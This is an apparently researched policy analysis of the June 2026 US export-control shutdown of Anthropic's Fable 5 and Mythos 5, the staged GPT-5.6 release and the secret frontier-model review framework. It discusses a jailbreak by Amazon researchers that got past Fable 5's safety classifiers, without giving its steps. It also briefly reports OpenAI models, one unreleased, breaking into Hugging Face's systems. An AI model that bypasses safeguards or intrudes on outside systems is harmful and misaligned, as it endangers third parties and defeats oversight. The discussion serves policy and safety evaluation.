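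These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new. They don't establish what the same technique could have drawn out of Fable 5 on harder targets, where the underlying model is much better than the eight. Anthropic says it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a minor jailbreak unlocks only routine work within that margin and not the model's dangerous abilities. Independent testers could check this by trying the technique on a range of difficult tasks and comparing the results with those of weaker models. One US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. The official did not say what the results were or whether the tests came before the letter.

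Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Most of the signers presumably had not seen classified evidence, if any existed.

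Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that the center, elsewhere in the department, was responsible for assessments. This is the clearest on-the-record link between the center and the June 12 decision, but Kessler only described whose job it was to assess models. He is not reported to have said that the center tested Amazon's bypass before the letter or recommended controls. Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

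### How a rule about foreigners shut the models down for everyone

Exporters normally look up whether a product needs a license for a given destination. According to Lawfare, an is-informed letter overrides the published rules for one company and takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that an ordinary rule goes through. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. BIS keeps the letters private and often follows them with a broader public rule.

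Is-informed letters also go through a shorter process inside government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler said that the letters don't need their formal approval and that this one had no interagency review.

Lutnick's letter covered exports to every country, and the deemed-export rule extended it to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. It would also have had to exclude people such as a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa, and the foreign nationals on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The company switched off both models for all users and kept its other models available.

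Lutnick apparently intended the models to go offline. One US official told Axios that Lutnick had called Amodei that day at Trump's direction. When Amodei called back after reading the letter and realized that the models would have to come offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Officials had used a licensing rule for foreigners to carry out a general recall, which they had no direct power to order.

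Axios reported that developers found automated tasks frozen partway through and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, which they had been using to find flaws in their own systems. Foreign politicians concluded that they couldn't depend on American AI. A British member of Parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the administration made Anthropic cut off allied governments in roughly the way it had tried to prevent at home a week earlier, when it directed its own agencies to make sure that no supplier could disable an AI system the military depends on.

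### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing regulation lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power to impose interim controls.

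The most serious doubt is whether anything was exported. Fable 5 users send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, but the model's weights stay on those servers. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict access through a chatbot at all.

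One way around the problem would be to treat each answer from the model as the export, since the user receives it. A Harvard Law Review essay finds that this doesn't fit the letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never mentioned individual outputs. Most of the answers that foreign users might receive did not yet exist on June 12, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

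It is also uncertain whether a model is legally "technology". The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify any item that Fable 5 was required for. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, extended export controls to model weights but not to the models themselves. The letter's worldwide scope is another difficulty, because the military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

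Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown was skeptical of the letter's scope but accepted that the models' reported hacking skills gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. However, the remote-access objection draws on BIS's own published position, and officials would have had trouble explaining to a judge why that position no longer applied.

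On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick many of these questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked which technical evaluations supported the decision, who had prepared them, whether other available models had the same abilities, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to have the department's letter struck down, while Anthropic itself had complied and negotiated.

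### The negotiations over Anthropic's models

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Fall and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, held technical meetings with them. The science office, the NSA and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part. One of Axios' sources said that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the models' behavior line by line with government specialists. But the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many experts say is impossible with current methods.

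The center seems to have had its greatest effect in the next stage. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. But the center and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, and Anthropic had to make more, according to the US official who described the talks to Axios. If the official is right, the center's technical judgment helped determine what Anthropic had to do to get its models back, even though the center had little to do with their removal. This account comes from one unnamed person who had an interest in making the process look rigorous.

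The main technical change was a new classifier trained to block the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it stops that technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to the less capable Opus 4.8. The 99 percent figure covers only one technique and is weak evidence of resistance to others. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks.

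Anthropic also says that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This confirms that the center tested them, but it is somewhat at odds with the official's account. The center may have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. It hasn't published its view, so the public has only a summary from Anthropic, the company being evaluated.

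The government restored access in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to an approved list of organizations, including their foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained blocked. According to an unnamed source, the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve its return a day later, though other agencies were satisfied. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1 after almost three weeks offline.

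Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now" presented. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had led to the decision. The new classifier was one change. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, access to their safeguards, computing power for government tests, and staff to work with the testers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick's letter recorded commitments to address security risks proactively and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

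The episode also showed that there was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. If officials had accepted such a scale beforehand, the argument on June 12 could have been about how the finding scored on it.

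### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown, according to a source cited in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on June 24 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The source said that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the science office then asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, confirmed that the company was limiting the release at the government's request but did not name the offices.

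This time the trigger was the model's ability, and nobody had reported a particular jailbreak. The source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI had previewed the model's abilities to the government. It also published its own test results, which were mixed. The flagship version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as much text. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "critical" level in its internal risk framework. It had also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to defeat the safeguards.

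Officials used no formal legal power, and Executive Order 14409 gave them none to stop the release. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. It said it had agreed because this was the quickest way to a broad release, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. But OpenAI could have refused only at considerable risk. Anthropic's best public model was offline during the negotiations, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

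About 20 partners got access to GPT-5.6 on June 26. The government approved them one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it shared names and the government gave feedback, and that the list would grow the following week (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the emerging system a "backdoor licensing regime". The restriction was much milder than Anthropic's, though, because the public had not yet started using GPT-5.6, so nobody lost a tool they relied on.

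The center tested the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to the company. Quartz (2026) nonetheless described the public launch on July 9 as following the administration's approval. The official was right that the law required no permission, but OpenAI had already said publicly that it was limiting access at the government's request.

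The center's role is clearer here than in the June 12 decision, because it tested GPT-5.6 between the limited preview and the public launch. But this account also comes from one unnamed source, who did not say what the center tested or found, or whether OpenAI changed the model or its safeguards as a result. According to a memo reported by The Information, Altman told employees in June that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks" after the preview. The general release came 13 days after the preview, so the center's tests may not have affected the date.

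## How far lost expertise explains the June decisions

The US government still employed capable testers in June 2026, when officials forced two Anthropic models offline within a day and then held back GPT-5.6. The testers had apparently tested one of the Anthropic models only days before it went offline. Critics had warned since February 2025 that the Trump administration was losing the people it would need to judge dangerous AI models, and the June decisions seemed to confirm those warnings. But lost expertise can explain the decisions only if the testers were too few, too poorly prepared or too far removed from the people deciding.

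### The argument at its strongest

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made the broadest version of the argument in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published four days after the shutdown. It said the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, purged the NSA's leadership for political reasons, and turned to a Treasury Department that lacked the expertise to lead on AI. It also said the cuts had "wiped out decades of in-house expertise" on cyber threats. On June 3, before either restriction, Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) had blamed the cost-cutting group DOGE for gutting the same security teams. Mulligan, a former Biden official, told Time that the cuts would also make people think twice about joining the government.

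Other critics emphasize the rules that Trump discarded. According to Just Security, the scheme for collecting developers' red-team results was meant to reveal the kinds of risk that officials reacted to in June. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) pointed out that many of the ideas the White House was discussing in May were already in the order Trump had revoked. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, add that standards and test procedures "cannot be spun up at the eleventh hour", so hurried decisions tend to rest on little evidence. Phillips-Robins advised Biden's commerce secretary.

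These points make a serious case. It takes years to assemble people who can tell a dangerous jailbreak from a trivial one, and longer for senior officials to learn to trust them. An administration that had kept those people and the reporting scheme might have anticipated Mythos in 2025 and agreed on how to respond. Instead, relative newcomers had to decide in an afternoon, with no procedure to follow.

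If lost expertise explains the June decisions, officials misread the technical evidence because nobody in government could correct them. They may well have misread it, since other models could reproduce what Amazon had shown, but the government still had people who could have corrected them. The center still had Paul Christiano and access to the model. It also had the few skilled people needed to check whether GPT-5.5, a public model, could find the same flaws. The Brennan Center itself says that the NSA largely escaped steep cuts.

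The timing of some departures also weakens the argument. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on June 18 that Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, was planning to leave, which would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. If he was still in his job on June 12, his departure can't explain what officials decided that day. CISA's losses are better evidence, because its red team could have judged how useful Amazon's technique was to an attacker. But no published account describes officials seeking that advice and finding nobody to give it.

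### What the public record establishes

Very little of the public record concerns motives. Lutnick's letter gives a legal ground, the companies' statements give dates and conditions, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". None of them names anyone who examined Amazon's finding before the letter went out. S&P Global reported that Kessler also declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns.

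Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, saw no sign in the first days' reporting that specialists at the center or the NSA had been involved. Press accounts could easily have missed a classified briefing, so his observation is weak evidence that none took place. The earlier report that the NSA was pushing for export controls suggests that some experts favored a restriction. Losing experts therefore would not necessarily make officials more likely to block a model.

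Congress also had trouble finding out. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, seven weeks after the shutdown, five senators were still asking which agencies and officials evaluate models and decide on restrictions. They also asked how the administration would distinguish among an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the developer could fix, and a capability too dangerous to allow. Commentators have therefore mostly inferred their explanations of the June decisions from the order of events and from what unnamed officials told reporters.

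### Experts whom nobody had to consult

Transformer offers the most direct alternative explanation, that the government had the expertise but didn't use it. If so, the testers would have been absent when officials made the decision and involved only afterwards, and the accounts fit this. Citing Politico, Transformer names seven officials who weighed in on the response, none of whom worked at the center: the National Cyber Director, the Treasury and commerce secretaries, Kessler and three White House aides. The center's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

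The administration had chosen this arrangement shortly before. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the June 2 order divided testing among national security agencies instead of giving the government's AI testing center the central role, reportedly because some officials wanted those agencies in charge. Within days, officials told the testing center to stop publishing its evaluations. A shortage of experts alone would not explain why the government took work away from those it still had.

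The two explanations overlap, however. Fall became director in April, only about two months before the crisis. A director with years of service and a record of good advice might have been harder to leave out. Turnover can therefore reduce an office's influence even when its scientists stay.

Without a statute, officials could lawfully ignore the center. They could also be expected to use a tool made for some other purpose and to have no criteria for restoring access, as happened with the export controls. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, the former Facebook security chief compared the shutdown with the grounding of an aircraft. Stamos said that Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must do to fly again, but Anthropic knew neither. Mozilla's chief technology officer similarly argues in Krikorian, *Mythos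 and Fable can make us all safer*, that the government had developed reviews and tests for turning models on but had written nothing about turning one off.

The lack of a law left officials free to improvise, but it can't explain why they acted within a day. Nothing prevented them from waiting for the center's opinion or giving Anthropic the details of the threat, so other causes must explain why they did neither.

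### Rivalry and hostility

One possible cause is competition for influence with the president. If it drove events, the outcome should have depended on who received a warning and who was in favor at the time. Amazon's warning reached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. He and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were already at odds over the response to AI, according to Axios. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favor before the letter and regained his standing through it. Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, Transformer reported, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

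The same rivalry had already shaped the executive order. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and David Sacks dropped his opposition after officials cut this to 30, according to the Brennan Center. But rivalry does not easily explain the events of June 12, because Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick all took part in the calls asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. It better explains why the center's view carried little weight and why the talks were so confused. The evidence for this explanation also comes largely from people involved in the rivalry.

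Officials hostile to Anthropic would probably treat it more harshly than a rival with a similar model. The administration was clearly hostile. On February 27, Trump had told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. After the shutdown, Mowshowitz quotes an administration official as telling Axios that people who had wanted to give Anthropic a chance were having second thoughts: "They screwed us." Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 remained on sale. In a British test that Krikorian cites, it completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview did so in three, a difference that could easily be chance.

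Other facts fit badly with a plan to punish the company. Officials had helped test Fable 5 for jailbreaks, did not object when Anthropic gave notice of its release, and lifted the controls after 18 days. A White House official also denied any connection with the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Stamos allowed for a charitable reading, that worried officials overreacted to something they didn't fully understand, and a less charitable one, that they wanted an excuse to punish a disfavored company. The public evidence doesn't show which is right. Distrust probably did affect how officials understood Amodei's request for more time and information, which they took as a lack of seriousness.

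Some commentators put part of the blame on Anthropic. Uren's *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (2026) presents the episode as a failure to manage a relationship. Just Security reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". A company that describes its product as a threat to national security does make it easier for officials to believe the worst about a jailbreak.

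### Whether anyone could have been ready

An American Enterprise Institute article describes an administration "caught flat-footed by a capability jump". The jump was real, as Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs with Mythos in April than in the previous 15 months combined. In May, Dean Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* doubted that any US agency could handle even the current challenges. Ball had advised the Trump administration on AI, so he had no obvious reason to make excuses for its critics or its predecessor.

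Speed was probably not the main cause, because the confusion would then have been worst in April, when Mythos Preview appeared. By June 12, officials had known about such models for two months. Jailbreaks, the immediate problem, were not new either. American and British testers had found in 2024 that public jailbreaks usually worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Biden's October 2024 memorandum had told the NSA to prepare rapid classified tests of models' hacking skills. Officials could not have predicted Fable 5's exact abilities, but they could have decided in advance what to do when somebody got past a powerful model's safeguards.

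### Why GPT-5.6 went differently

The treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later comes closest to testing these explanations. The center had the same director and, as far as anyone has reported, the same scientists, yet GPT-5.6 went on general release soon after the center tested it. A staff shortage that lasted all June can't explain why officials handled the two companies so differently.

The order of events can explain much of the difference between the two cases. The center apparently tested Fable 5 before anyone had warned about Amazon's technique, so its results may not have addressed the question that officials later faced. With GPT-5.6, officials asked for more assurance first, and the center then tested the model. The talks with OpenAI had also begun earlier, when there was no reported bypass to dispute and no members of the public would lose access. Officials may also have learned from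 the first case.

The process was still improvised in the second case. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives told reporters they couldn't explain how the White House was approving customers. Better relations and more time made the outcome less disruptive, but neither gave the company access to a written standard. Two cases are too few to establish how much each difference mattered, and one of them is known partly through a single unnamed source.

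### Whether the shutdown was a mistake

All these explanations apply only if something went wrong. Defenders of the decision can reply that officials had warnings from Amazon and at least five other companies, faced a developer that would not withdraw its product, and may have had classified evidence. Waiting could have led to serious harm if the warnings were right. If officials saw a 5 percent chance that the bypass was serious, a shutdown was reasonable as long as the harm it would prevent in that case was more than 20 times the harm it would cause. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the decision, accepts that the White House might prove to be right. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards, because some day a company will insist that a dangerous model is safe.

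Accounts differ on how serious the bypass was. Fox Business reported that it opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Stamos said that Amazon had not claimed this. By his account, Amazon's researchers did not get Fable 5 to do what makes Mythos unusual, which is to search a huge body of code for hours and chain the flaws into a working attack. Fox's account would easily justify acting quickly, but if Stamos is right, a few hours of testing could have prevented the shutdown.

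The defense is much stronger for a short pause than for what followed. It doesn't explain why officials withheld details that Anthropic needed to fix the problem, or why they also cut off the vetted defenders using Mythos 5.

Other critics think government control of releases is itself the mistake. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, argues that companies' freedom to release models now depends on standards devised in secret and enforced at officials' discretion. He also complains about newcomers to AI policy with little technical background, but better-trained officials would not remove his objection, because they would have the same unchecked power, even if they used it more skillfully.

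Ball warns that giving the government control over models that find software flaws could leave everyone's software less secure, because governments sometimes keep flaws secret for spying or attacks, while software companies almost always want to repair them. He also saw an informal licensing system at work by May 4, after the White House had refused to let Anthropic share Mythos more widely. If he is right, the June shutdown extended an existing practice and was not only a moment of panic. Ball objects to unlimited government control, but he still wants the state to have a clearly limited role. His remedy relies partly on expertise, since he wants the center to help define which cyber abilities pose an unacceptable risk.

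### June 2026 with the old staff and rules

Some of the steps taken in June 2026 would probably have changed much more than others if Trump had kept Biden's order and the institute's staff, BIS had finished its reporting rule, and agencies had met the deadlines in the October 2024 memorandum.

| What happened | What the earlier system would have added | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic told officials about Fable 5 before release | Quarterly reports on planned training runs | Small in June, larger before April |
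| The center apparently tested Fable 5 | Very little, since the 2024 agreement already allowed it | Small |
| Amazon's warning went to Bessent | A lead office for testing, with help from the NSA and a stronger CISA | Moderate |
| The Commerce Department restricted both models | No threshold and no power designed for the purpose | Small |
| Anthropic switched the models off for everyone | Nothing, since the deemed-export rule was the same | None |
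| The center and the NSA tested the new safeguards | More specialists and more tests prepared in advance | Possibly a faster return |

The reporting scheme would have been far too slow for June 12. Companies would have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, but the shutdown came about one day after Amazon's warning. The scheme also covered developers' own red-team results, but Amazon found this bypass. Published reports from the institutes would also have come too late, since their 2024 reports came out weeks after the models did and Fable 5 had been public for only three days.

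Pre-release testing would have improved little, because the 2024 agreements had survived; a spokesperson described them to Axios as "ongoing". Any larger improvement would have had to come from how officials handled Amazon's warning. If a lead office had been established and the NSA had already tested several models, someone could have told Bessent within hours whether the technique gave attackers anything new, though he could still have ignored the answer.

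Officials could easily have made the same decision even if the experts had stayed. The earlier system had no power to stop a release and no agreed score that would justify stopping one, so there was no shutdown procedure to lose when they left. A commerce secretary in January 2025 could have sent the same kind of export-control letter, with the same legal weaknesses. Lost expertise therefore explains the poor preparation better than it explains the order to shut the models down. Officials could act without consulting their own testers, which explains more of the order, and distrust of Anthropic probably made them quicker to do so.

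Under the old system, however, staff would have had almost 17 more months to improve their tests, learn from several generations of models and perhaps write the missing procedure. They could also have learned from reports on training runs, months before April, that a model like Mythos was coming. It is uncertain whether they would have used that time well, because the institute would still have had little money and no authority over releases. But there is better evidence that the 2025 changes did harm by removing this chance to prepare than that they did harm by leaving the government without any particular expert on June 12.

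## The voluntary review framework and who controls it

Ten days before the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline, President Trump told federal agencies to design a standing procedure for reviewing frontier models. They finished it around August 1, 2026, but the White House has not published it. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the procedure apparently excludes open-weight models. Over the same months, White House officials took more control of the center and restricted what it publishes.

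### What the order provides

In early May, the White House's options for an executive order included a stronger system, a formal government review of new models before they reached the market, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block their release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, roughly follows that approach.

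Trump nearly signed the order in May, but the White House abruptly postponed it after inviting top AI executives, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both Lennett and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describe the final text as nearly identical to a May draft. But CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that the final version lacked some provisions that the industry had opposed. The accounts may disagree only about how much small edits matter. For example, cutting the review window from 90 days to 30 takes away two-thirds of the testers' time by changing one number in the text. It is unclear whether the White House made that cut before or after the May draft.

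Most of the order deals with defending government networks and critical infrastructure. Its section on frontier models gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director then decides which models have crossed it. The threshold is also classified, and officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will be covered. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can on a federal standard.

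Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers can't opt out of this part, because the NSA has to maintain the benchmark whether or not any company cooperates. The agency could presumably run it on any model it can buy or download, but it still needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, probably because the order was a response to Anthropic's Mythos, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* explains. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or was unusually good at evading human control. Biden's 2023 order listed both dangers alongside cyberattacks. The center can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements with developers, but whether a model is designated as covered does not indicate whether it poses those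 risks.

The order's text in the Federal Register provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave officials three days would be within the terms. The order sets no interval between the release to partners and the public release. Press accounts often misdescribe this access as a 30-day review before public release.

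Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. Officials' dispute with Anthropic over a South Korean company's access to Mythos shows why the government wanted a say. Being chosen is also commercially valuable. Ropes & Gray warns that the framework could create tiers of companies, with some regularly getting the best models before their competitors.

The section's final clause bars officials from using that section to create mandatory licensing. Agencies can still restrict models under their existing legal powers, which another provision preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose model leaked from a government computer would have to sue under some other law or its own contract with the government.

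### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete. The next day, staff went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. To explain why the framework was still private, the official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who heard about the meetings, as reported by Axios and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

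| Question | Executive order, June 2 | Framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models? | No mention | Outside the framework |
| Who reviews? | "The Federal Government" | Officials from several offices |
| Which version? | No mention | As close to launch-ready as possible |
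| What protects the model? | Rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Developers and officials choose them jointly | Unknown, including whether any foreign government qualifies |

According to these sources, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A broad reading of "national security risk" could include biological weapons, which would make the framework wider than the benchmark. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities, which would keep it as narrow as the order.

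The limit on employees' access is also ambiguous. Nolan takes it to mean that a company's staff could use their model less, or not at all, while officials review it. This would be a significant restriction because developers use unreleased models in their own work and sometimes cause harm with them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But the sources may have meant government employees, since the order requires protection against insider risk.

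Officials want nearly finished models so that they can test roughly what users will get. But a developer close to launch has little time to retrain a model or redesign its safeguards. Reviewing earlier versions would give more warning but could miss abilities that appear late in training.

Excluding open-weight models fits the administration's wish to see American ones adopted worldwide, which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross repeated at a security conference on August 4. The exclusion probably makes little difference for Chinese models, because Z.ai or DeepSeek would be unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency anyway. It matters more for American companies that publish their weights, because officials can act effectively on such a model only before its release. Some of these companies dislike the exclusion because, they told Nolan, customers may come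 to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

There is no public list of the companies that have joined. Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology reports that the White House announced no agreements and that no participant has publicly described a final one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI probably take part, since they commented jointly on a draft and the White House accepted their request to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference.

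The center's place in the framework is equally uncertain. In August the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do, while the White House science office worked on testing standards. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, many of them run by the center. By October, Reuters said the center had a role in the framework but did not say what it was. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

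Critics with very different views object to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a licensing regime "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's system.

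Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because detailed tests of hacking skill could help attackers choose or improve their own models, and developers could train on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the procedure, since an attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing how long a review takes, who makes the decision or how a company can contest it. In an August 3 letter, five Democratic senators asked for this separation, with a public explanation and a classified annex if necessary. They also asked whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

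### One model's path through the framework

The public does not know which models, if any, have gone through the August framework. The closest documented cases came just before it. The center tested GPT-5.6 before its general release on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its model 3.5 Flash Cyber. An NSA official quoted by Defense One (2026) in August did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. The steps below therefore describe how a hypothetical model would go through the framework, based on the order's text and the reported terms.

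Suppose an American company wants to give a new closed model to trusted partners and first asks officials whether the model is covered. The NSA presumably has to run its benchmark on the model to find out, but the order provides for access to a model, and for rules to protect it, only once it is covered. The framework may fill this gap. If the NSA director decides that the model isn't covered, the framework's review ends, however dangerous the model's biological capabilities may be.

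If the model is covered, the company can hand it over on March 1. Officials put it in secure storage, log everyone who uses it and begin their tests. The center took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. At that pace, the results would arrive on March 23, and the company would have eight days to fix any problems and have the model tested again. Meanwhile, the company and the government agree on a list of partners. On March 31 the partners get the model, and the company can release it to everyone else whenever it likes.

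Suppose that on March 23 the testers find a simple jailbreak that unlocks the model's full hacking skills. They can tell the company and ask it to wait. If the company refuses, the order gives them no power to stop the release, and the Commerce Department would have to use export controls, which would raise the same legal doubts as in June. No public standard defines how serious a finding must be to justify a delay. Since no single agency runs the review, the company may also get different answers from different offices, as reportedly happened with Fable 5 in June.

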